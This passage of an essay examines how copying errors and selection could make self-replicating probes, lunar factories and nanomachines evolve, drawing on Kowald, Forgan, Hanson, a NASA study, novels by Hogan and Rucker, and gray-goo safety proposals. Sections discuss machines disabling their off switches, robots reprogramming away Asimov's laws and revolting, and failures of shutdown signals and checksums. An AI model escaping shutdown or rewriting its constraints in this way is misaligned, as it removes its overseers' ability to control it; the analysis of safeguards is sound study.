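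As with the migration of Moore's artificial plants, an error could easily break the stopping rule, and selection would favour the probes that lost it. Of all the arguments from mutation in the dispute, this one depends on the fewest lucky accidents. Many human body cells stop dividing after several dozen divisions, and most cancers bypass that limit. The comparison with cancer comes up repeatedly in this debate, including in the passage quoted in *[LINK] Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI*, where a mutated probe might become a "technological cancer".

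### Kowald's worn-out probes

Errors can also accumulate in the machinery while the program stays perfect. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres*, compares probes to living cells. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, are partly protein, so inaccurate ribosomes can make even less accurate ones. The error rate stabilizes if the ribosomes are accurate enough, but otherwise each generation is worse than the last until the cell can't make proteins at all. A probe's machine tools make the tools of its daughter probes, so errors could build up in the same way. Biologists call this collapse an error catastrophe, but it differs from Eigen's because it can happen "without a single bit being changed".

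In Kowald's model, every copying loses 5% of a probe's ability to function. After n generations the remaining ability is 0.95^n, and copying takes longer as it falls:

time to copy = 425 / (0.95^n − 0.1) years.

The first copy takes 500 years and the twentieth more than 1,600. Probes stop copying themselves when their ability to do so drops to 10%, after about 45 generations. With stars five light years apart and probes moving at 1% of the speed of light, the first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 another 114,000. The probes never get beyond 225 light years. Many civilisations could then exist, each surrounded by a small sphere of failing machines.

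The 5% loss guarantees this outcome, as any loss that repeats forever would. Kowald grants that a probe accurate enough to avoid the collapse is possible, but argues that nobody would want one, because fewer quality checks make copying faster and builders who live at most a few thousand years care about results from nearby stars. His explanation therefore depends on motives rather than a law of engineering and, like Sagan and Newman's, works only if every civilisation makes the same choice.

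The limit on distance also depends on flights being short. If each probe built ten copies and sent them to widely separated regions, the eleventh generation would number 100 billion, enough for every star. By Kowald's formula, those probes would still have 57% of their original ability. They would have to survive voyages of thousands of light years, but there would be only eleven rounds of copying instead of thousands.

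*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) rejects Kowald's explanation because "genetic integrity" would prevent a cumulative error catastrophe. This misses his point, since protecting the program doesn't sharpen a worn cutting tool. The paper also argues that expansion continues as long as probes copy themselves faster than they fail. That is true if probes fail independently, but not if every probe inherits the same decline.

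A better reply is that tools can make things more accurate than themselves. Workshops have made very flat steel plates from rougher ones by grinding or scraping three against one another in turn. A probe could also check its measurements against the wavelength of light, which is the same at every star. The blog post *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) distinguishes errors in information, which codes can correct, from physical errors, which call for measurement, feedback and testing.

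### Predators among the probes

The cannibal probes that the Nadjs predicted became a proposed solution to the Fermi paradox. If some probes mutated into predators, they might eat the others until few were left to see. Forgan tested this with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use to model predators and prey such as foxes and rabbits. He placed 500 stars in the part of the galaxy most suitable for life, linked neighbouring stars, and let predator and prey probes travel between them.

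At a single star, his equations are

change in prey = 0.6R(1 − R/20) − 1.333RP

change in predators = RP − P

where R is the number of prey probes and P the number of predators, both in thousands, and time is in millions of years. Without predators, the prey would level off at 20,000. With them, the populations rise and fall for a while and then settle. Setting both changes to zero gives 1,000 prey and about 430 predators. The predators have removed 95% of the prey, but Tipler's argument needs only one probe per star.

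Forgan got similar results across the whole network. When few probes travelled between stars, the populations took 200 to 400 million years to settle. When he varied growth rates, resources or traffic from star to star, some populations kept rising and falling, but large numbers of prey survived. He concluded that predation is "weak at best" as an explanation of the paradox.

The size of the surviving population depends heavily on how well the predators catch prey. If they were a thousand times better at it, and multiplied accordingly, the same equations would leave an average of one prey probe and about half a predator at each star. With so few probes, one accident can wipe out a local population. The equations can't represent this because they allow fractions of a probe to survive. Forgan's model therefore shows that predators wouldn't necessarily clear the galaxy, but it doesn't rule out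 the possibility.

A stronger reason for doubt is the distance predators would have to make up. Keith Wiley points out in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) that the original probes spread outwards in all directions at top speed. A predator that arises 1,000 light years behind the front, and is no faster, stays 1,000 light years behind. It might catch up in one direction if it stopped less often to copy itself, but not in every direction. The front would already have passed through the solar system by the time the predators arrived.

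*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) criticises some of Forgan's assumptions but agrees that predators can't explain the silence. It describes a simple way for predators to arise, through a mutation so large that the altered probes no longer recognise the originals as their own kind and treat them as raw material. Deliberately built hunters, which *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* also attributes to Sagan and Newman, don't require mutation.

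### Selection at the frontier

The economist Robin Hanson asked which colonists would end up at the leading edge of an expansion. His 1998 model treats stars as oases and applies to people, machines or anything else that settles one oasis and sends "seeds" to others. He assumes that colonists want different things, or can come to, and that each colony acts on its own wishes. In the model, nobody can own an empty system, so it goes to whoever lands there first.

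Under these conditions, the colonies that advance fastest make up the front. Suppose a colony stays at its star long enough to launch 1,000 seeds. If one in 100 survives the trip, it founds ten new colonies. A rival that launches 100 seeds much sooner founds only one, but that one is further out and has the next choice of empty stars. As long as a colony at the front founds more than one successor, some variant can pull ahead by founding fewer and moving faster. The process stops when each colony at the very edge founds one on average. Those colonists use almost everything they gather for travel, the waste that Hanson's title refers to.

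Selection also strongly favours tougher seeds. If dust destroys all but one in a trillion, halving the rate of destruction raises survival to one in a million, because the chance of surviving the whole trip becomes the square root of what it was. Halving the rate again raises survival to one in a thousand. Hanson therefore rates a trillion plain seeds as equal to a million seeds that penetrate twice as well.

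Another explanation of the empty sky, based on Hanson's model, is that colonists swept past long ago, leaving large regions with unused resources and few inhabitants, most of them hurrying to catch up. But Hanson says a wall of colonisation should then be visible at some distance, along with the remains of seeds. In *Re*, an online exchange, Hanson (1998) conceded that it sounded plausible that mutants would settle down as "squatters" behind the front, though he hadn't modelled them. If they exist, the explanation is weaker, because an abandoned region full of raw materials would suit machines that no longer race to expand.

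Hanson's result needs heritable variation, though not necessarily random mutation. Colonists who start with different aims and pass them on would be enough. It also needs many generations. *Space races* argues that short hops between neighbouring stars give selection plenty of time to work, whereas a programme that sends probes directly to distant targets has few generations and may never reach Hanson's outcome. Hanson (2008) adds the condition that the colonists don't coordinate, but probes that all follow one accurately copied program would be almost perfectly coordinated.

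### Arguments from 2026

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, a recent paper, extends Tipler's argument beyond a single galaxy. It argues that if probes can cross one galaxy in a cosmically short time, there is no good reason to treat galaxies as isolated from one another. The strength of this argument depends on how fast the probes travel. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light could get here in 25 million years. Tipler's cheap probe, at 30 kilometres a second, would need 25 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed.

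*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) allows that old civilisations might have spread, but suggests that probably nobody would notice. It suggests that civilisations must first survive long enough to develop space industry run by artificial intelligence, and may then expand in ways that are hard to see. The proposal follows Sagan and Newman's warning by not relying on unlimited copying. It needs no mutation and only limited growth, but it is hard to test because the evidence would be hard to see.

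The oldest objection to Tipler is that nobody knows how to build a probe that copies itself. Jonathan Katz wrote in 1982 that there was no evidence for machines "capable of turning rocks into rockets". Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) makes the objection more specific. A probe must turn asteroid rock into finished parts without supplies from home, including parts that are hard to make, such as electrical insulation and packaging for computer chips. It must also still work after its materials have aged for 10,000 years or more in transit.

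Engineers use the word "vitamins" for parts that a self-copying machine can't make and has to bring along. Even a small need for them limits how many copies can be made. If a 1,000-tonne probe can make 99% of its own mass, each copy needs 10 tonnes of vitamins, so a probe that sets out with 100 tonnes of spares can supply only ten copies across all generations. A civilisation worried about runaway probes could deliberately impose this limit by leaving one essential part out of the instructions. A copying error would be very unlikely to add the missing instructions.

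## Robots that mutate and compete in novels by Rucker and Hogan

NASA had already paid for a plan to turn lunar soil into factories when Katz raised his objection in 1982. A team at the University of Santa Clara in California drew up the plan in the summer of 1980, and Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) published it in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. The team wanted factories that would change only when people changed them. Two novels from the same period describe robots that change in ways no one designed. In Rudy Rucker's *Software* (1982), a scientist mutates his robots on purpose because he can't design a mind. In James P. Hogan's *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983), a damaged spacecraft starts a line of faulty robots that continues for a million years.

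### NASA's lunar factory

The plan began with a "seed" of 100 tons of machinery delivered to the Moon, a mass that Freitas and Merkle explain NASA could expect to launch. Robots would melt soil into a floor of basalt slabs and dig more soil from a pit around the edge. A circular factory on the slabs would extract the useful elements, shape them into parts and assemble the parts into more machinery. Within a year, the seed was meant to make everything it contained.

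A factory that could copy itself would save a great deal of time. According to Freitas and Merkle, a group that studied the same idea calculated that a 100-ton factory that couldn't copy itself would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells. If the factory first spent ten years copying itself, with the number of factories doubling every year, there would then be 1,024 factories, and they would finish the job in another six years.

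The Santa Clara team also proposed a "Fertility Test", in which a robot builds a copy of itself and the copy has to build another. This would check that the copy had inherited the ability to reproduce. The team thought von Neumann had barely addressed whether a line of machines could improve over generations.

People could override the factories from outside at any time, and the factories' instructions could limit the number of generations. In one plan, every factory builds three copies and then switches to making goods, so copying stops after three generations, with 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories. A signal from Earth could also cut the power. The team was less confident about machines weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes, which might become too numerous to control, and suggested building predators to hunt them. Manufacturers could also sell sterile factories that lacked some program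 needed for copying, but the team expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" to make them fertile again.

The team doubted that engineers could guarantee an intelligent machine's good behaviour. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had proposed three laws for robots: protect people, obey people and protect themselves, in that order of priority. The team reasoned that an intelligent machine that could repair itself might reprogram itself to get around such laws, or rewire itself if engineers had put them in permanent circuits. The team then asked what a machine would need, at a minimum, to find and disable its own off switch. It would have to be able to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs and rebuild its own hardware.

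That list covers only machines that work out how to escape. A factory with a faulty radio receiver keeps running after the shutdown signal without forming any concepts, and if the fault comes from its instructions, its copies will have it too. Suppose one factory in a field of 1,000 has such a fault. When people switch off the other 999, the faulty one gets all the soil and sunlight. Engineers could design the factories to stop unless they keep receiving a signal, so that a broken receiver would shut a factory down. But a factory would still keep running if an error disabled the check itself.

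Elsewhere in the chapter, the team did consider the effects of selection. If one machine neglected its other work to copy itself, its descendants "might soon become dominant in the machine population". Cooperation and cheating could also evolve without anyone programming them. Machines that happen to repair others like themselves and dismantle strangers leave more copies than machines that help everybody. Once machines recognise relatives by a signal, an unrelated machine can give the signal to get repairs, which favours machines that can detect the fraud.

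### A factory with no master plan

NASA's catalogue entry, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), dates the chapter to November 1982, and Hogan's novel came out the following year. The team already knew of Hogan and cited a 1979 work of his, almost certainly the novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, when it warned that consciousness might appear in computers unplanned.

The prologue of *Code of the Lifemaker*, which Baen has online as *The Searcher*, begins more than a million years ago, when an unmanned alien ship lands on a planet rich in metals. Its robots build a factory, which builds a second factory and then makes goods for the aliens, while the construction crew moves on to start another. Fifty years later, the ship flies into radiation from an exploding star, which damages its programs. Further explosions wipe out the aliens. The ship drifts for a hundred thousand years before landing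 on Saturn's moon Titan, a frozen world with seas of methane.

There it builds Factory One, which needs a file explaining how to make robots. The damaged software mishandles the file, and reproduction develops in stages:

1. The ship sends the plan for each type of robot to the robots themselves, keeps nothing in the factory's databank, and erases the original.
2. No robot has enough memory for the whole plan of its type. Hogan calls one type "Fred", and each Fred keeps a different portion.
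3. To make more Freds, the factory's Supervisor program collects the portions by radio and joins them. It doesn't store the result, so it has to repeat the process for every batch.
4. The Supervisor can learn to save effort. It finds that some Freds hold about half of the plan, and starts to use matching pairs.
5. The programs for starting up a new Fred are missing too, so the Supervisor copies whatever programs the two parents contain. These include the instructions for making Freds, and each new Fred therefore leaves the factory with half a plan of its own.

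The copying is unreliable, so some plans lose instructions and others gain duplicates. Many of the resulting Freds fall over during testing, and the factory breaks them up for parts. If only one altered design in twenty works, a factory has to build twenty robots to get one that works, but it recovers the metal from the other nineteen.

On Titan, how well robots do in the field affects what the factories make next, because the only plans are inside the robots. If a Fred falls into a methane sea, its half-plan is lost, while one that is still running when the factory calls may become a parent. If the Supervisor had stored one good plan in the databank, every later Fred would have been built from it, and an error in one Fred would not have been passed on.

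Some robots also inherit a piece of the ship's software that sends the factory requests for more robots of their type, raising the urgency until the factory grants them. Orders for these robots soon fill the whole production schedule, so the factory stops making goods for the aliens. The NASA team had warned about this kind of selfish machine, and Anderson's rafts would probably have stopped delivering metal in much the same way.

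But a factory can't survive with only one greedy type of robot, because it also needs surveyors, miners and scavengers. Factories with a balanced mix last longer and start more new ones. Selection among robots can therefore work against selection among factories. At Factory Fifty, newly built robots start dismantling the factory at its output end and deliver the pieces to its input end, until it stops. Selection among factories would be slow to correct such faults, since there are only dozens of factories at first and a bad site can ruin a good design.

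### Competition for parts and the origin of sex

Usable metal is scarce on Titan, where ice covers most of the rock. Factory Thirty-two can gather raw materials but can't process them, so its robots take them to Factory Forty-seven, which happens to make parts for Thirty-two's scavengers. Elsewhere, the scavengers use up the scrap, then the dead factories, and then start taking apart working robots. Robots that don't react to these attacks die out, while others develop ways to fight or run. The most successful factories produce defenders that attack any unfamiliar robot, showing the preference for relatives that the NASA team had described.

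Then a line of factories appears whose robots have no working radio and have to travel home and plug in to deliver their half-plans. The defect proves useful, because these robots can search for metal beyond radio range and react faster than robots that wait for instructions from a distant computer. But reproduction becomes less reliable, because a half-plan has to wait in the factory's memory until a matching half arrives, and a busy Supervisor may delete it first.

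Some mutants solve this problem by passing their half-plans to other robots, which have to clear some memory for them. If the incoming code replaces whole programs, the receiver usually dies. If it replaces a few less important instructions in many programs, the receiver only becomes slower and clumsier until it reaches the factory, where it delivers a complete plan and gets its missing instructions back. Hogan calls these receivers female. They are vulnerable while they carry the extra code, so selection favours males that stay to protect them and females that choose such males.

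Robots can share plans without developing two sexes. In Hogan's novel, any robot can at first give or receive plans, depending on circumstances, just as most land snails can play both roles. Hogan explains that the demands of each role increased small differences that already existed. That could happen, but only if robots do better by specialising than by taking turns.

Combining plans brings separate improvements together more often than accident alone would. Suppose 1% of the first halves of plans contain an improvement to a robot's legs and 1% of the second halves contain an improvement to its eyes. If the halves are paired at random, one new robot in 10,000 will get both. Without pairing, the second improvement would have to arise by accident in a line that already had the first. If that accident happens once in a million copies, only one new robot in 100 million will get both.

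Pairing also breaks up good combinations. In the early system, a Fred carries only half of the plan that built it, so it can't pass on both its legs and its eyes. This weakens inheritance but doesn't remove it, just as people pass only half of their genes to each child. A half-plan therefore spreads furthest if it works with many partners. When robots from different factories begin to exchange plans, most of the offspring don't work, but the few that do give selection new kinds of robot to act on.

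The prologue ends before anything like intelligence appears. By the time people reach Titan in the twenty-first century, the machines' descendants include the Taloids, thinking robots with rulers and a religion.

A million years may be enough for these robots to evolve minds, because they start with advanced alien software and can already see, move, find ore and repair one another. If a generation takes a year, they have a million generations, compared with about 40,000 for human ancestors at 25 years each. By the same arithmetic as for Anderson's rafts, about 2,200 changes, each with a 1% advantage, could spread one after another, and combining plans lets many spread at once. Lem's energy argument against lasting intelligence also has less force here, because the ship's factories run on nuclear fusion rather than sunlight, which is about ninety times weaker at Saturn than at Earth.

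The beginning of the story is harder to believe, because the ship has to keep working after a hundred thousand years in space and each accident has to damage the copying system without stopping it. The exploding star explains only the first errors. Later ones come from the faulty copying software, which every new factory inherits. If that software had been much worse, the robots would have passed the error threshold and died out.

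### Why Cobb Anderson evolves his robots

Hogan's aliens never wanted their machines to evolve, but Cobb Anderson relies on evolution in *Software*, a novel later collected in *The Ware Tetralogy* (Rucker, 2010). In 2020 he is an old drunk in Florida with a failing second-hand heart. During his career he created the "boppers", robots that now have their own city on the Moon.

Cobb got the idea from the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent set of rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In the boppers' museum, a hologram of Gödel explains that people can't turn all their mathematical intuition into rules, but that a machine equal to this intuition might exist and somebody might even discover it. Cobb concluded that people can't design a robot as clever as themselves but might be able to evolve one.

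This claim goes further than the mathematics. If human mathematical ability is equivalent to a machine, Gödel's theorem implies that people can't prove both which machine it is and that it makes no mistakes. An engineer could still build the machine without that proof. Cobb gives a more practical reason in a recording at the museum, where he says that bopper programs are too complex for anybody to write.

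In Rucker's novel *Software*, Cobb started with thousands of simple programs in a bank of computers. For fifteen years he tested them, deleted the weaker ones, changed the survivors at random and let pairs of programs merge. This was selective breeding, because Cobb chose the tests. A short essay on the novel, also called *Software*, compares his method to genetic algorithms, which engineers use to search for solutions to difficult problems by the same steps. If Cobb's computers ran one round an hour, they would have produced about 130,000 generations in that time.

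In Rucker's novel, the first thirteen robots went free on the Moon in 1995, and nobody designed the conditions that decide which ones survive there. Each robot, or "bopper", lives for ten months, and within that time it has to collect enough parts to build its next body, or "scion", and copy its mind across. A bopper that fails dies permanently. Chips are scarce, and constant inflation removes the boppers that can't keep up. Two boppers can also "conjugate", or merge their programs.

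Random change continues as well. All boppers have to plug into a machine called the One, apparently about once a month, since the tenth session comes at the end of a ten-month life. Each session erases recent memories and many learned skills, so the bopper has to look for new and perhaps better solutions. Cobb says he altered the robots' programs with cosmic rays, and Hlavaty (2019) likewise connects the rays with the rebuilding every ten months.

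A scion also inherits what its parent has learned, except for anything the One has erased. The NASA team had pointed out that an intelligent machine could have access to the instructions it passes on, whereas an animal's brain can't rewrite its DNA.

Most random changes to a working program should do harm, yet the boppers seem to suffer little. Ralph Numbers, the oldest of them, has had thirty-six rebuildings, or about 360 sessions with the One. He would have an even chance of surviving that many only if the risk of ruin in each were no more than about 0.2%. Either the changes are very mild or boppers have some way of undoing them. Backup tapes could help, as when a friend restores Ralph from one made a few hours before enemies destroyed his body. But the same tapes could also undo a useful mutation, and Ralph has kept his basic program intact for almost twenty years.

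### How the robots stop obeying

The first boppers had Asimov's three laws built in. In 2001, after an unusually long session with the One, Ralph found that he could refuse to follow them. He then showed the other boppers how to reprogram themselves, and they revolted.

Only six years, or about seven bopper lifetimes, had passed since the boppers' release. That was too little time for natural selection to build a complicated new ability, starting from thirteen robots. But one error may be enough to break a restriction, as with a probe's stopping rule, and a bopper that no longer obeys people can spend more time and parts on its scion. Suppose Ralph had kept his discovery to himself, and each robot in his line had built two scions every ten months while the other twelve only replaced themselves. His line would have outnumbered theirs after forty months. Teaching the other robots was faster,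 because Ralph's descendants didn't have to replace them.

Cobb had wanted a revolt. He tells Ralph that he expected some bopper to break free within a few years and didn't want "to father a race of slaves". The NASA team had similarly asked whether people would still have a right to command machines that had evolved complex social behaviour. After the revolt, the authorities tried Cobb for treason but couldn't prove anything because, as he puts it, nobody could expect him to control a random process.

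The prosecutor had a good answer to this, because Cobb had also given the boppers an unalterable order to keep plugging into the One, which many of them dislike. A bopper that stayed away would keep its skills and might live longer than ten months, so selection should favour losing that order too. If Cobb could protect it for twenty-five years, he could presumably have protected the order to obey. Cobb might have replied that it is easy to check whether a robot has plugged into a machine, whereas protecting people takes judgement in every new situation. The NASA team would have expected both orders to fail eventually in robots that could rewire themselves.

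### Large boppers and small ones

By 2020 the boppers are close to civil war. Ten or fifteen of them have grown into enormous machines, including a hotel, a museum, a spaceship and a chip factory named GAX. GAX persuades one of its skilled workers to hand over a copy of his mind, uses the worker's old body as a remote-controlled tool, and locks the other workers out. They can let GAX absorb them or go without work. When they try to break in, GAX uses a slab of fused silicon to kill two of them, neither of whom had a scion.

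The large boppers also collect human minds, which requires cutting up the brain. They want Cobb's mind and promise him a robot body in return. Cobb's heart is failing, so he accepts, although a digger robot named Wagstaff tries to stop him.

Hlavaty describes a conflict between large boppers that want a single consciousness and small ones that want to stay independent. Ralph at first sees the large boppers as the next step in evolution, but he also believes that boppers have advanced only through struggle. If the large ones absorbed all the others, there would be much less struggle and variation. If the One produced a useful change once in every thousand bopper lives, ten thousand small boppers would get ten such changes every ten months, but fifteen large ones would wait an average of about 56 years for the next. The large boppers would have to rely on planning instead, with help from the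 minds they had absorbed.

Even the largest bopper has to plug into the One. The small ones decide to attack GAX just after its tenth session, when it has moved into a new scion and is vulnerable.

In *Wetware* (1988), set ten years later, the robots, called boppers, decide to start building people, according to Rucker's summary of *The Ware Tetralogy*. Ten years is only twelve bopper lifetimes, far too few for mutation and selection to produce anything as complicated as a human being. So the boppers have to design these people, whereas Cobb could only get boppers by letting them evolve.

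## Gray goo and the claim that engineered replicators need not evolve

In *Software*, Cobb Anderson evolves his robots because he thinks nobody can design them. The American engineer Eric Drexler expected people to design their replicators down to the last atom. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described "assemblers", machines too small to see that would build things, including more assemblers, by putting atoms in place. He warned that runaway replicators could destroy the living world. He also argued that engineers could make replicators that never evolve, but the warning became far better known.

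Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, quotes the main warning that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real plants, and that tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The claim about leaves is reasonable, since solar cells in the 1980s turned more than 10% of sunlight into electricity and most crops store 1% or less. Nanotechnologists called the danger gray goo, though the replicators needn't be gray or gooey. Drexler remarked that machines that could wipe out life might still be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass".

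A gray goo disaster doesn't require any mutation. If exact copies of one artificial bacterium multiply faster than natural bacteria, natural selection favours the copies and their share of the total rises. But the artificial bacteria themselves stay the same, because the goo could evolve only if its members had heritable differences.

As University of Toronto Magazine recounts, Michael Crichton based *Prey* (2002) on Drexler's idea, but the novel's swarms of tiny flying robots evolve. The company that makes them deliberately gives them programs that adapt, so it never tries the precautions Drexler had in mind.

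### Keeping the instructions fixed

Drexler thought machines would be bad at evolving even without special precautions. In a 1989 paper comparing living things with molecular machines, he argued that organisms evolve well partly because their parts adjust to one another. If a mutation gives a mouse longer legs, its skin, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit. If a random error makes one gear in a gearbox larger, the gearbox jams. This is a good reason to doubt that copying errors would give a machine new abilities, but a weaker reason to trust a restriction such as a probe's stopping rule, because a single error can break it.

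In 2000 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, published safety guidelines meant to rule out both kinds of change. The institute recommended error-free copying of instructions, encrypted blueprints, dependence on artificial supplies or broadcast signals, and built-in limits on how long devices could work.

To copy their instructions without error, replicators could test each copy with a checksum, as a von Neumann probe might. A 128-bit checksum has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so a randomly garbled copy will match by luck once in that many trials. If 0.1% of copies contain an error, the share of copies with an undetected error is

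0.001 / (3.4 × 10^38) ≈ 3 × 10^−42.

Freitas estimates that the smallest workable replicator would weigh about 1.7 × 10^−18 kilograms, and that the carbon in all living things would yield about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of machines, or about 7 × 10^32 replicators. Even if they consumed the whole biosphere, the chance that any of them carried an undetected error would be only about one in 500 million.

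But this calculation assumes that the checker always works. Suppose one machine in a trillion leaves the assembly line with a checker that accepts everything. One copy in 10^15 would then contain an undetected error, or 7 × 10^17 altered programs in the same population. A longer checksum wouldn't reduce that number. Most of these errors wouldn't be copied again, because the next machine would have a working checker and would find that its program didn't match the checksum. The exceptions are errors in the instructions for building the checker. If one error in a million disabled it without doing other serious harm, about 700 billion machines would have programs that produced descendants with no working checker.

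The calculation also assumes that errors are random and independent of the checksum, but a single fault can affect both the program and the checksum. For example, a machine's stored program might decay before the machine calculates a new checksum from it. Every faithful copy of the decayed program would then match that checksum.

A checksum cannot stop people who want replicators to evolve, because they can leave out the checker or alter the program and calculate a correct checksum for the new version. Freitas thought that machines able to eat the biosphere were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". He expected them to come from a long, deliberate effort or from experiments in artificial life, perhaps using programs that mutate and compete, like Cobb's. He therefore called for an immediate international moratorium on artificial life experiments in nonbiological hardware, but would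 allow software simulations.

The Foresight guidelines recommended encrypting a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error would randomise it. The machine decrypts the blueprint to build a daughter, but gives the daughter a copy of the encrypted version. Von Neumann's replicator also used its tape both as instructions and as something to copy, but without encryption. An error in the decrypted version may spoil one daughter, but the daughter doesn't pass it on. An error in the encrypted version turns the whole blueprint into noise, so natural selection has no slightly altered designs to work with.

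Common encryption methods wouldn't be enough. With many of them, one wrong bit garbles only one or two 128-bit blocks, and with some it changes just one bit of the decrypted text, which is an ordinary mutation. Designers would need a method in which one wrong bit scrambles the entire file. They would also have to make sure no simple fault could cause a machine to copy the decrypted version instead.

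### Supplies, broadcasts and counters

A replicator that needs an artificial part or chemical, such as the "vitamins" that a self-copying probe might have to carry, can't multiply where nobody supplies it. Biologists have since tested this safeguard in *E. coli* altered to need an artificial amino acid. In 2015, two American teams each reported finding no mutants that could grow without the amino acid among a hundred billion or more cells. That is impressive for bacteria, which mutate readily, but a full-scale gray goo would contain more than 10^21 times as many replicators.

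Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on molecular manufacturing, proposed removing the instructions as well. In his broadcast architecture, a central computer sends each construction step to all the assemblers at once, and they carry it out without storing a plan. The assemblers therefore have no inherited program that could mutate, and copying stops if the broadcast stops. NASA's lunar factories would have needed a working receiver to receive a shutdown signal, whereas one of Merkle's assemblers would sit idle if its receiver broke.

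In theory, limiting replicators to 60 generations would also prevent them from consuming the biosphere. If every machine makes one copy per cycle, 60 doublings starting from one of Freitas's smallest replicators produce about two kilograms of machines, while consuming the biosphere takes about 109 doublings. But each machine has to pass on a different generation count from the one it received, so the count can't be part of a program that must never change. It needs separate protection, and an error that resets it to zero gives that machine's descendants another 60 generations.

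Freitas and Merkle also expect a replicator to wear out or suffer damage after making a finite number of copies. This is much less useful as a safeguard, because if each machine makes ten copies and then breaks, the population still grows tenfold in every generation.

In their survey, Freitas and Merkle adopt a distinction between "replication", which can be a fully planned process that makes exact copies, and "reproduction", which involves mutation and leads to evolution. They consider evolution highly undesirable in assemblers. But as with Taylor and Dorin's maker-replicators, one inherited error that gets past the safeguards can turn replication into reproduction.

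### How fast gray goo could spread

Freitas's paper was the first detailed attempt to calculate what gray goo could do. He assumed that a replicator would need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing else limited them, its descendants could consume the biosphere in about 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours.

The replicators would also have to reach their food. Replicators released at a single site and carried by the wind at ten metres a second would need about a month to cover the Earth. An attacker could cut this to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million sites about 20 kilometres apart.

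Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machines releases 100 megajoules, which the Earth must then radiate into space. He calculates that the replicators would have to spread the job over about 20 months to keep the warming to about 4°C. Satellites could detect faster replicators more easily by their heat.

But the figure of 20 months looks too long. It implies that the last doubling alone releases about 5 × 10^23 joules, while Freitas says elsewhere that burning the whole biosphere would release only about 10^23. Replicators that live on biomass can't get more energy out of it than it contains. They could also use sunlight, but that sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. In his calculation, an Earth that is 4°C warmer radiates about 10^16 watts more than before, so it could radiate away 10^23 joules in about four months.

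Early detection doesn't depend on that figure. If replicators copied themselves every 100 seconds, ten million tonnes of them, about two-millionths of the mass of all living things, would give off 10^16 watts. People could therefore detect the heat and respond before much of the biosphere was gone, provided they had a defence ready. Freitas and Merkle later judged that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort.

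Replicators might also run out of energy before they had turned all the carbon in living matter into machines. Freitas estimates that living matter contains about 10 megajoules of recoverable energy per kilogram, so replicators would have to use up ten kilograms of it to build one kilogram of machines. At that rate, biomass alone would supply enough energy for fewer than half of the machines that could be made from its carbon.

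Some of Freitas's other scenarios give less warning. In one, replicators float in the air, live on sunlight and build themselves from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Starting from a single machine and ignoring the time needed to spread, they would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and nearly all of it three and a half hours later. They would then shade one another, as Moore's artificial plants would have, and stop growing exponentially. Hal Finney's *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), a message to an online discussion, questions whether anybody could build such a machine from those four elements, since most larger designs in nanotechnology need others. The need for other elements might also protect living things on the ground. In Freitas's figures, sulphur is so scarce compared with what existing designs need that waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

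### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

By 2004 Drexler wanted to stop people associating nanotechnology with gray goo, and he told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term. That June he and Chris Phoenix, director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology* (Foresight Institute, *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators*, 2004).

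In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines that can operate on their own. A factory could contain many tiny machines fixed in place, each adding something to a product as it passed. Such a factory could make the parts for another factory, so production could still grow exponentially. But the machines inside couldn't move about, use natural materials or mutate gradually.

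Suppose a one-kilogram factory can make a second one in 1,000 seconds, the time Drexler had earlier estimated for a manufacturing system to produce its own mass. Twenty doublings would give about a million factories in less than six hours. Together they would weigh about 1,000 tonnes, and building them would take at least that much refined raw material. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, the last doubling would need about 50 gigawatts, the output of some fifty large power stations. The owners could stop the growth by withholding the material or the power.

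*Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a news report on the paper, says Drexler still considered runaway replicators physically possible. He and Phoenix thought building one would be very difficult and almost nobody would have a reason to do it. They still wanted a ban on such machines, but were more worried about other weapons. Drexler later complained in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'* that an Australian newspaper had quoted him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology, then two sentences later mentioned a far more serious danger from non-replicating weapons. He called the gray goo scenario "an obsolete distraction".

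Phoenix and Drexler answer the fear of an industrial accident well, because a manufacturer would gain nothing by making its factory able to live in a forest. Their argument is less convincing against the fear of deliberate attack. Freitas had already described an attack in which replicators multiply secretly, then stop copying themselves and begin to destroy. Such a weapon needs the abilities that Phoenix and Drexler's factory lacks. Dneprov's Cookling wanted his crabs for much the same purpose.

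In a July 2004 report for the British government, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anybody would develop self-replicating mechanical nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and they advised regulators to concentrate on more pressing matters. They were confident because nobody knew how to build such machines, whereas Phoenix and Drexler were confident because they saw a better way to manufacture things. Only Phoenix and Drexler's reason would still hold if chemists learned how to build assemblers.

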